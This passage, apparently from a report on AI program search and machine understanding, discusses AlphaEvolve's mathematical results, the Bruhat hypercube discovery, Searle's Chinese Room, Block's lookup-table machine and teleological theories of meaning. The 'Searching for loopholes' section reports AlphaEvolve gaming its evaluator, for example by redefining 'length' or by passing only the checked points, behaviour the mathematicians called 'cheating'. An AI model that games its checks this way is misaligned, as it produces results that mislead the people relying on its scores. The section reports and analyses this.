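Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. They concluded that it was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had found time to try, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They were judging one system in 2025, and other AI systems have since solved much harder problems.

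Expert advice almost always led to much better results, and sometimes a little was enough. One problem concerned a q-by-q grid with arithmetic that wraps around. The aim was to choose as few points as possible so that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points are all chosen. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found ways to leave out a number of points that grows like q log q. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how. It immediately found constructions that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched it. When q is 10,201, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million.

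The hint contained no method, so AlphaEvolve must have found one using the evaluator's scores and the knowledge in its language models. But the hint may still have revealed something about the method, because an exponent of 3/2 suggests a construction that uses the square root of q. An expert who reads the literature knows which exponents are worth aiming for, and can pass on some of this knowledge by naming one.

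### Searching for loopholes

AlphaEvolve also found ways to raise its score without solving the problem. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it at only finitely many points. The search may find a function that is positive at those points and negative in between. Better programming skill makes this problem worse. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One said that when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". Another reported a program that defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant.

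These programs fit the evaluator very well. Selection depended only on the score, so they improved the score, like the agents in Baum and Durdanovic's market that exploited a bug to create money. A search can therefore accumulate information about its evaluator that doesn't help solve the intended problem. The mathematicians had to notice when this happened and close the loopholes in the evaluator.

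The people who wrote AlphaEvolve's scores also had to reward partial progress. One mathematician wanted to find a small number of flat cuts that would slice every edge of a shape, but the search rarely found a complete solution and had little to guide it towards one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing incomplete solutions, with a high penalty for each missed edge. The mathematician worried that slicing 99% of the edges might be a very different problem from slicing all of them. Deciding what counts as progress takes knowledge of the problem, which in AlphaEvolve comes from the person who writes the score.

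### The hypercube found overnight

*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which AlphaEvolve's program led to a theorem. The theorem concerns permutations, the different orders in which n things can be placed. The Bruhat order arranges these in a structure where one permutation is above another if you can reach it from the lower one by swapping pairs of things, with every swap leaving the list further out of order. Some parts of this structure have the shape of a hypercube, which generalises squares and cubes to any number of dimensions. A hypercube of dimension d has 2ᵈ corners, one for each way of making d independent yes-or-no choices. Mathematicians would like to know how large d can be.

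The mathematicians started with a related number, the d-invariant, which a computer can calculate quickly for any pair of permutations. For the pairs that matter here, it equals the dimension of the hypercube between them. The mathematicians already knew how to reach 2n − 4 when n is even and 2n − 5 when n is odd, and wanted to know whether higher values were possible.

The mathematicians first tried FunSearch with a cheap language model. One run, scored only on n = 11, found a program that reached 17, which is 2n − 5. The same program reached only 13 for n = 13. Another run started from this program and raised that result to 21, again 2n − 5, by changing one number. Each run had fitted a single case. The mathematicians compared the runs, tried other values for the number by hand, and found one that seemed to give 2n − 5 for every n.

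With AlphaEvolve, they scored each program on its average result for every n from 10 to 50. Their prompt gave the known values, asked for a general construction and ended with "You got this! I believe in you!!!" After several hours the programs were doing slightly better than before. The mathematicians left the search running overnight, and it found a program whose results grew faster than any fixed multiple of n. The run tried between 3,000 and 5,000 programs, and its language-model calls would have cost about 70 dollars at public prices. The improvement is largest for large n, as these values from the formula they later proved show:

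| n | Earlier construction | New construction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

The program was long, and it was hard to tell from the code what it was doing. One routine almost never ran, and another searched through many constructions but always chose the same one. Williamson (2026), one of the paper's authors, says in *AI and humanity's long conversation* that it took several days to "decompile" the program into something with human meaning. In the slides for an earlier lecture, *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?*, Williamson (2026) credits Ellenberg with noticing that the result has a simple description when n is a power of two.

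The first permutation comes from numbering the positions from 0, writing each number in binary and reading the digits backwards. With eight positions, 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The whole list is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The second permutation is the same list in reverse order.

The case of n = 4 shows why a hypercube lies between the two lists. A permutation can be drawn as a 4-by-4 grid with one mark in each row and column. The permutations between the lists are exactly those with one mark in each quarter of the grid. Each half of the grid (top, bottom, left and right) then contains two marks, which slope either up or down. These four choices are independent and together determine the whole grid, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such permutations, the corners of a four-dimensional hypercube. For eight things there are 12 choices, and for n = 2ᵐ there are m2ᵐ⁻¹. Ellenberg and colleagues proved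 that this construction gives a hypercube for every power of two, and that its dimension is at least half the largest possible.

### Dividing the credit

The program that the search found could produce the right permutations for sizes well outside those it was scored on. Like the adding loop for triangular numbers, it contained no explanation of why its answers were correct. The task had not mentioned hypercubes, and the working part of the program only needs a rule for building a pair of permutations from a smaller pair. The mathematicians supplied the argument about marks and slopes.

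The search kept surprisingly little of what it found. Ellenberg and colleagues found earlier programs in the logs that produced the right permutations for powers of two. The search had dropped them because they did very badly at other sizes, and 16 and 32 are the only powers of two between 10 and 50. The mathematicians knew that the largest possible d-invariant never falls as n grows, so they could have credited a program that reached 32 at n = 16 with at least 32 at every larger size. But they had not built this into the score, and the search made no use of it. The method for powers of two survived only because it later reappeared in a program that also did well at other sizes.

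The idea of reversing digits probably came from the language models, since programmers have used it for decades. The same permutations also appear in work on spreading points evenly. Ellenberg and colleagues searched the logs for signs that AlphaEvolve had drawn on that work and found none. This doesn't settle where the idea came from, because a model may use something from its training without mentioning it. The logs do suggest that the models had a useful idea and that the evaluator was needed to pick it out.

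Williamson gives a reason to credit language models with more than a stock of ingredients. Someone predicting a missing symbol in a geometry proof will often be wrong if they know only which symbols are common, but can be almost certain if they follow the geometry. A model also couldn't look up the answer in a list of word sequences, because most sequences are new. Williamson found no Google results even for "tickled an echidna". Williamson concludes that a system that predicts text very well must have "some sort of understanding". The argument makes it hard to believe that such a system relies only on stored phrases. It doesn't show what the system uses instead, or whether a model that suggests reversing the digits has any idea why this would help.

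The mathematicians chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and already suspected that large d-invariants had something to do with hypercubes. They had also found the pair of permutations for n = 8 before the search began, but they noticed its binary pattern only when a program produced the same pattern at larger sizes.

On the morning after the run, the people and machines together could produce the permutations, but nobody involved could explain them. They already had some understanding of the problem, if that means being able to solve new cases of it. If understanding also requires grasping the reason, the mathematicians reached it days later.

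### Proof without understanding

In January 2026, Williamson called this the only case he knew of in which AlphaEvolve had given a solution for general n. Georgiev and colleagues had reported others, including constructions that work for infinitely many prime numbers. For one of them, AlphaEvolve found the construction, a second AI system, Deep Think, proved a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No person had to work out why the construction was correct before the computer confirmed it.

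Williamson argues that mathematicians have long used proof as a substitute measure of understanding, which is hard to assess directly. This worked because people rarely had one without the other. That began to change in the 1970s, when the proof that four colours are enough for any map relied on a computer to check thousands of cases. The mathematician William Thurston thought the resulting controversy reflected a desire for "human understanding" of the proof and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. A more recent proof, about whole numbers that satisfy a² + b² = c², takes up 200 terabytes.

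Artificial intelligence has widened the gap. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, and that the proof was found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because of this check, anyone can accept the theorem without following the argument.

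Williamson expects more proofs of this kind and, because of Goodhart's law, thinks mathematicians will have to change what they reward. The law says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A field that rewards proofs will get more of them as machines improve, whether or not anyone understands more mathematics. This concerns human understanding, so it is compatible with Williamson's view that language models have some understanding of their own. If a system found a proof that no person understood, the system itself might or might not understand it.

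### Trial and error in human thought

Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, argue that people's theories grow by trial and error. In their view, a person makes small and partly random changes to a current theory and tends to keep the ones that fit the evidence better. They compare this to repairing a ship at sea, where the sailors can replace a plank at a time but need the rest of the ship to stay afloat while they work. Their account offers a possible reply to a sceptic who says that even the best of these searches only tries things and keeps what works, while a mathematician has insight.

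People often seem to do better than this, because they can tell in advance which ideas are promising. Bramley and colleagues answer with the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1960 argument that any process that beats blind trial must be using something earlier blind trials discovered. An animal with eyes can avoid obstacles without bumping into them, but evolution had to find eyes by trial and error. A mathematician's good judgement would similarly rest on earlier discoveries, some inherited and some learned.

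An experiment by Zhao, Lucas and Bramley supports part of this account. Participants had to work out how "magic eggs" change the length of sticks. The rule was to multiply the stick's length by the number of stripes on the egg, then subtract the number of spots. An egg with two stripes and one spot would turn a stick of length 3 into one of length 5. A program that generated rules at random in a simple language for such rules would produce this one about once in 31,000 attempts.

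All participants saw the same six examples, but in different orders. One group started with eggs that had both stripes and spots, and nobody in it described the rule exactly. The other group started with eggs that had no spots. Almost half of this group found the rule, and its predictions for new cases were right 45% of the time, compared with 22% for the first group. Bramley and colleagues explain the difference with a library much like DreamCoder's. People who saw the simpler eggs first could work out the multiplication, store it as a single idea and then add the subtraction. The others stored a complicated wrong idea and tried to build on it.

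The experiment is good evidence that people reuse what they have already worked out. It's weaker evidence that they come up with new ideas at random, since someone who reasoned carefully from each set of examples would also find the simpler order easier. Campbell's argument still works against the simplest form of the sceptic's objection. Human insight may itself have grown out of trial and error, so we can't conclude that a search has no insight just because it works that way. We would have to look at what the search retains and what it can do with what it has retained.

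Program search is less like human thinking in how it uses and keeps knowledge. Bramley and colleagues accept that people use their existing models of the world to predict, explain and plan, and that they generate new ideas blindly only where these models give no guidance. People also keep the results and connect them with everything else they know. DreamCoder keeps its library, but only for one set of tasks. In the AlphaEvolve run, the search kept what it gained in its population of programs, and the mathematicians had to connect it with the rest of mathematics.

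People can also change what they are looking for. AlphaEvolve searched for programs that increased the d-invariant throughout, because users write the evaluator and the system can't alter it. Ellenberg and colleagues looked at the results for n = 8 and n = 16, saw that a related polynomial had the form a hypercube would give, and set out to prove something they had never asked the search to find. Bäuerle and colleagues saw mathematicians revise their goals this way all the time, often stopping an experiment after a short run and starting again with a different definition of success. This could be described as a search over questions, which only the people carried out in these experiments.

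## The Chinese Room and the lookup table

The mathematicians judged AlphaEvolve's programs mainly by their output, and most tests of understanding work similarly. Two well-known arguments imply that no such test is enough. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a computer could run any program and answer every question well without understanding anything. If he is right, a search can't produce understanding merely by finding the right program. Block (1981) argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a machine could behave just as a thinking person would and have no intelligence at all. On that view, a search might produce an intelligent program, but nobody could be sure of it from the program's answers alone.

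### The man in the room

Searle was responding to programs, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored general information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that the programs literally understood the stories.

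Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify Chinese symbols only by their shape and tell him which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the first batch contains general information of the kind Schank's programs stored, the second is a story, and the third is questions about the story. The people outside call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer that follows the same rules has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either.

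In later work he gave a more general version of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a statement from 2010 that contains three premises:

1. What makes something a particular program is its form, meaning its rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. Minds have content, because thoughts are about things.
3. Form alone is not sufficient for content.

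It follows that running a program is not sufficient for having a mind. Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The room is supposed to support it because the man has the whole program but has no idea what any of the symbols mean.

Searle's Chinese Room argument concludes only that nothing can understand solely because it runs a certain program. He thought that machines can think, since brains are machines, and that an artificial machine might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. *Searle's Chinese Box* (Hauser, 1997) therefore calls the argument a "dud" against the claim that computers can think, which is different from the claim that thinking is nothing but computation.

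### Who or what would understand?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing inside him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections to that assumption. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations that help us catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole imagines asking the room questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not be true of the man or express his memories. The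 same man could run another program that answers in Korean, with a different life story and no apparent knowledge of Chinese. Cole argues that if running these programs creates any understanding, it belongs to other minds whose beliefs come from the programs, not to the man or the computer.

Cole's argument shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether anything in the room understands it, but it doesn't show that a mind other than the man's exists. Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply simply insist that the system must understand, which is a fair complaint if their only evidence is that the answers are good. The thought experiment therefore neither proves nor refutes the third premise.

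The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle says that anyone who adds these causal connections to the world concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He also thinks the connections make no difference. In his version, some of the symbols reaching the man come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the robot's legs, but the man knows neither fact and only follows the rules. But the reply is about the robot, and the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the robot's contact with the world could give the symbols meaning.

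In the brain-simulator reply, the program imitates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, whose connections match those between the nerve cells. The system produces answers in Chinese, but he thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce mental states, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

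However, a simulated pocket calculator really does add numbers, so we need to know whether understanding is more like rain or more like adding. Searle would reply that a calculator doesn't know that its "4" means four. He may be right, but this reply assumes that a program's symbols have no content of their own, which the examples were supposed to show. He also doesn't specify which powers of the brain matter for understanding. He says that only experiments could show whether something other than a brain could have them, and compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. Until somebody identifies those powers, nobody can check whether a computer has them.

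### Programs that nobody wrote

In Searle's thought experiment, programmers wrote the rules, whereas a search finds a program without anyone writing it. On Searle's premises this makes no difference. *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers, 1992) describes the assumption Searle was attacking as the idea that a computational model could in principle capture everything important about human cognition. That assumption sets no condition on where the model comes from. A programmer and a search could arrive at the same adding loop for triangular numbers, and a person could follow it without knowing that it counts dots.

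The same applies to a trained network, because a patient person could do its arithmetic by hand. A language model with eight billion weights performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, the first word would take about 500 years. Searle could also accept that evolution, which Baum regards as a search over programs, produced creatures that understand. He would say it did so by producing brains with the right causal powers, and that finding the right program would not have been enough.

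Programs found by search do create a difficulty for another of Searle's claims, that any content a computer seems to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use it. On his view, the computer's states have derived meaning at most. This is easy to accept for Schank's programs, since people chose what each symbol would stand for. But nobody chose the Othello network's internal board. If Searle is right, the board seems to have been about nothing until researchers found and interpreted it, although the network was already using it to predict moves. He could accept this and say that the board had effects without content, but he can't explain its apparent content by a programmer's intentions.

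### Baum's answer

According to Barbu's review, Baum's reply to Searle in *What Is Thought?* is a version of the systems reply: a man who had memorised a program that could answer any question in Chinese would in fact understand Chinese. Barbu objects that this misses the point, because the thought experiment describes someone who passes the test without understanding. Searle has certainly described someone who would say, in English, that he understands no Chinese, but the disagreement is about whether that person does understand it.

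Baum's theory also suggests why the room is so persuasive. When we hear about a man with a set of rules, we may picture a huge rulebook in which he looks up each question and copies out the answer. That book would be a lookup table, not the kind of compact program that Baum thinks understands. Searle doesn't specify whether the man has a lookup table or a compact program. Damper, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, makes the related argument that the thought experiment fails because it leaves its audience to fill in too many details.

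A lookup table needs a separate entry for every question about every story. For the hamburger story, a more compact program might have the man keep a few marks on scratch paper, including one for whether the customer has eaten and another for whether he has paid. The man would follow rules to update the marks as the story went on and use them to answer many different questions. If somebody secretly changed the first mark, he would give wrong answers about the meal. So the marks would be an internal model in this report's sense, even though the man didn't know what they stood for.

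Compactness alone doesn't refute the third premise, though. A short program is as formal as a long one, and Searle allowed his opponents "any formal program you like". The man could still follow a thin book without understanding it. If anything, a thin book makes it easier to imagine him memorising the whole system.

Baum therefore has to rely on his premise that exploiting the structure of the world gives a program's parts meaning. Barbu thinks this conflicts with Baum's statement that running a program is "always equivalent to pure syntax", since a mind that was only syntax could have no meaning. But the premise and the statement are compatible, because whether a program exploits the world's structure depends on the world as well as on the program. A program that finds short routes through Paris would be useless in a city with different streets, even though its form would be the same. Baum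 can therefore agree that form alone doesn't give a program's parts meaning, and say that they have meaning when the form fits the world and the program uses that fit to solve problems.

Searle could reply that the fit explains why the program works, but not why its symbols mean anything. Baum's answer is a good reason to distrust Searle's picture of the rulebook. But to defeat the argument, Baum would have to show that meaning consists in exploiting structure, and his theory only assumes this.

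### Can a rock run a program?

Everyone in the dispute so far has assumed that there is a fact about which program the man or the computer is running. Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam later challenged this. As Barbu explains, Putnam argued in 1988 that if we may group physical states however we like, any open physical system runs every finite automaton, a simple kind of program with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Searle argued that syntax exists only relative to an observer, so somebody could treat a wall or a stomach as running any computation. Barbu thinks Baum's theory is vulnerable to both arguments because Baum doesn't explain what it takes to run a program.

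Suppose a traffic light's program cycles from red to green to amber and back to red, and a rock in the morning sun warms by one degree a minute, from 20 °C to 25 °C. If we count 20 and 23 degrees as "red", 21 and 24 as "green", and 22 and 25 as "amber", the rock goes through the colours in the order the program requires. With more measurements and a longer list of labels, we could match the rock to everything a computer does while it answers a question in Chinese.

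If this is all it takes to run a program, anyone who thinks the right program is enough for understanding must accept that the rock understands Chinese. The alternative is to say that programs exist only in our descriptions of things, but then running a program can't explain why anything understands.

Chalmers replied in 1996 that running a program requires the right causal organisation, which a matching sequence of states doesn't provide. A program specifies what would happen in other circumstances as well as what does happen. Suppose pedestrians can press a button to keep the traffic light red for an extra minute. The labels on the rock describe only one sunny morning, and nothing about the rock would make it stay "red" for longer if a pedestrian needed more time. If the program had started in a different state, the object would also have had to go through the states that follow from that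 one.

Chalmers added a condition for programs whose states have many parts, such as the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts must affect one another in the way the program specifies. A memory of 100 cells, each on or off, has about 10³⁰ possible states, and each would have to lead to the right next state. Engineers build computers to do this, but a rock has no such organisation. Chalmers conceded that very simple programs, with no inputs and no separate parts, run on any object that contains something like a clock and a dial. This concession seems harmless, since nobody thinks such programs understand anything.

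Chalmers's reply is convincing about rocks, and it lets Baum say that his programs run on some objects and not on others. It doesn't defeat the Chinese Room, because the man and his papers do run the program by this standard. But it makes the first premise less useful to Searle. Even if a program on paper is nothing but form, a running program is a physical process whose many parts affect one another in a particular pattern. Searle then has to explain why that causal pattern could never be enough for content, and the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't explain it.

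### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

Two systems can also behave in the same way but have completely different causal organisations. Block's example starts from all the conversations that two people could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed. A large team picks out every conversation in which the second person's replies are sensible and records these on tape. To make the replies sound like one person's, the team might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

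When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences. It continues this way for the full hour and has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type. But it only looks things up, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

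Block's target was the idea behind Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed answers from a person's. He first improved the idea by removing the judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced, and defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His lookup-table machine has this capacity but no intelligence, so the definition must be wrong. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the inner workings that produce it.

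Block argues that he is not just giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning, because our ordinary idea of intelligence already takes into account how behavior is produced. He supports this with a case that Georges Rey told him was true. A man plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white on one board and black on the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so they are playing each other. His moves are brilliant, but once we learn how he chose them, we no longer take them as evidence that he is clever.

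The machine's jokes also come from other people, since a programmer thought of each one. But Block explains in a note that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because people wrote its answers. It would be just as stupid if the tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident. The same must be true of a table that a search has found. Nobody would have thought of its answers in advance, but the machine would still only look them up.

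*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One apparent difference from an intelligent person's behaviour is that the machine can't discuss events that happened after the programmers finished the tape. Block answers that ignorance of recent events is not a lack of intelligence, and that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. If the tape contains whatever such a person would say, it is hard to see how an hour's conversation could distinguish the machine from that person.

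Block's argument excludes only certain kinds of processing, so it doesn't show that no machine can think. He expects an intelligent machine to have general methods for learning and solving problems, and says its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. He also argues that intelligence doesn't require processing information as people do. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but whose minds work very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He admits he can't say much about the "richness" that the lookup table lacks.

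Block also rejects Searle's more general conclusion and thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, even if a little man inside does the work. When such a system is unintelligent, he thinks this is because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. On Block's view, then, a search might find an intelligent program, but researchers would have to examine how the program works to know whether it was intelligent.

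### How large the table would be

No physical search could find or store a lookup table with an entry for every string of 20 words, even if the vocabulary were only 1,000 words. There are 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ such strings. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the table would need about ten billion Earths even if every atom could hold an entry. A search that had tested a billion billion entries every second since the universe began would have covered less than one part in 10²⁴ of the table.

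Most of those strings are gibberish, so a table of sensible sentences could be much smaller. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes for the sake of argument that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A very large data centre might manage a table with 10¹⁵ entries. But a sensible reply usually depends on what the speakers have already said, so the table must cover sequences of remarks as well as single ones. An economical version of Block's machine stores a tree of conversations, with only one reply to each remark, and its size depends on how many remarks the judge makes:

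| Remarks by the judge | Branches in the tree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 50 (about an hour) | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The original version, which stores whole conversations of 100 sentences, would need up to 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a definition fails if it is wrong in any possible case. He imagines a universe in which matter is infinitely divisible, so that the tapes fit inside a machine the size of a human head. This defends the conceptual point well. If the machine would be stupid in that universe, then intelligence does not consist in giving sensible replies, and the size of the table in our universe is irrelevant.

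The example is much weaker as a warning about real systems. A program that fits on an actual computer and can talk sensibly for an hour with someone who may say anything must work out at least some of its replies, because a table of all the possible conversations would be too large to store. A table would also satisfy the theorems about capable agents, but no agent could store one that covered long enough tasks.

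However, a program that isn't a table doesn't necessarily have a good model. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with some tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA picked out the word "father" and might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A hybrid that only had to match real people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble, would not have to perform as well as Block's perfect machine. Block thinks such tricks merely postpone the point at which the memory becomes impossibly large, but that may be enough for a test of limited length.

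A search could easily find a hybrid of this kind, because any mixture of stored cases and rules that works will score well. The many local rules in the Othello network show that even a system with an internal board can rely on special cases. A lookup table also doesn't need to be as large as Block's when the test is small. The table for the triangular numbers needed four entries, and a program could pass an exam of 1,000 fixed questions by storing 1,000 answers, if the search that produced it had access to the exam.

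## Whether selection, learning or contact with the world gives internal states meaning

The man in Searle's room could follow a compact program as blindly as a lookup table, so showing that a program has an internal model doesn't answer Searle. Some philosophers think the man lacks something outside any program, because internal states get their meaning from contact with the world or from the history of selection or learning that shaped them. If such a history can give states meaning, a search over programs might too, because it tries many candidates and builds on the ones that work.

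### A dictionary and an octopus

Suppose someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words to look up. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to explain the *symbol grounding problem*, which is how a system's symbols could mean something without a person to interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that this question is narrower than Searle's, which was whether a machine could understand.

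Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, the system would keep copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors and extract the features that distinguish categories. These categories would ground a basic set of symbols, which the system could combine to define the rest. If it could already recognise horses and stripes, it could learn "zebra" from the words "horse with stripes". In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad still distinguishes direct grounding through the senses from indirect grounding through words.

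In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that has access only to words. It taps an underwater cable that two people on separate desert islands use to send each other telegraph messages, and it learns the statistical patterns in those messages. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself, although it has never seen a coconut or a tree. Bender and Koller thought it would fail if somebody asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the islanders may never notice the switch. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to have meaning only for the people who read them.

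Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that adding senses would solve the problem. Linking the word "dog" to an image of a dog connects two internal states, but it doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick, but like the octopus, it would only continue sequences that others had produced.

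Harnad could reply that a robot would encounter real dogs, not recordings of them. But contact alone doesn't seem to be enough to give an internal state meaning. A thermostat is in direct contact with the air around it, and philosophers still disagree about whether the bend in its metal strip can misrepresent anything.

### How a history could give a state meaning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that causes alone can't determine what a mental state means, because then no state could be mistaken. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in the dark and thinks it is a cat. If a thought meant whatever causes it, hers would mean "cat or small fox" and would be true. Teleological theories deal with this problem by appealing to functions. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts pumped blood and that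 is why animals have hearts. In the same way, a state could have the function of tracking cats even when a fox sets it off.

Fred Dretske (1988) thought that learning could give a state such a function. Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs whenever a certain tone sounds but doesn't affect its behaviour. If pressing a lever after the tone brings food, the rat learns to press it, and the state comes to trigger the pressing. Learning gave the state this role because the state indicates the tone, so Dretske would say that what the state indicates helps explain the rat's behaviour.

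In Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, what a representation means depends on how it is useful to whatever responds to it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was nearby, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. Honeybee dances work similarly but have more detailed content, because the direction and length of the dancer's run correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. The sender and receiver can also be parts of one animal, such as its eyes and its muscles.

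Karen Neander (2017) looked instead at what produces the state. On her theory, a state of the visual system represents red if evolution selected the system for producing that state in response to red. Light reaching the eye also causes the state, but the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object. Neander therefore takes the state to represent the object's colour rather than the light.

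These theories suggest an argument about found programs:

1. An internal state has content if selection or learning shaped it to track something.
2. A search over programs shapes some of a program's states to track features of its domain.
3. Therefore those states have content.

The conclusion is about content, not understanding. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that teleological theories do not usually explain how anyone grasps a meaning.

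### A copy without a history

The best-known objection to the first premise comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Molecules in a swamp come together by chance to form an exact copy of Davidson. This Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so on the standard teleological theories his thoughts are not about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues in which this was the main reason for rejecting such theories.

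Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition about Swampman is wrong. People once found it natural to think that water could have been something other than H₂O, and they were also mistaken. David Papineau argues that the theory describes what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen.

Papineau's reply is less convincing for programs, because a program really can come about by chance. Typing six symbols at random in Gauthier and Urban's language would produce the adding loop about once in 7.5 million attempts. With much more luck, random typing could also produce a program with an internal model, identical to one found by a search. Anyone who thinks content requires the right history must say that the states of the program found by search are about something and those of the randomly typed one are not, even though both programs solve the same problems in the same way.

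Enumeration is an awkward intermediate case. The tests explain why the engineers have the program it returns, but the program's parts were never useful to an earlier version. In genetic programming, by contrast, a part can spread because it helped the programs that contained it, much as genes do in Neander's account of biological functions. Gradient training has no competing ancestors, but it adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the error, so Shea's theory, which counts learning as well as natural selection, would cover it.

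For Shea, a state's content can also depend on what the state has contributed to the survival of the system it belongs to. If so, Swampman's states could acquire content once they had helped him stay alive for a while. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, argues that his thoughts have meaning from the start, because they fit the world so well that it makes sense to treat them as optimised to fit it, just as a grandmaster's moves make sense if we assume a desire to win. This avoids the counterexample, but it makes a state's actual history irrelevant to its meaning. On this view, a search would be a good way to find states with meaning but wouldn't be what gives them meaning.

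Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that even when there is a history of selection, it explains only a poorer relation to the world than content. A frog might be good at aiming its tongue at insects, for example, without any of its states being true or false. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection depends on two separate demands and works only if teleological theories have to meet both.

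*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleological theories explain what a state means in a system already organised to use its states, but not how that organisation first arises. Searches over programs could help explain this. In the block-catching experiment, the researchers supplied sensors, nodes and a way to move, and evolution found the connections that made them useful. Researchers could follow this process generation by generation, which is impossible for the evolution of frogs.

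### Flies, food and falling blocks

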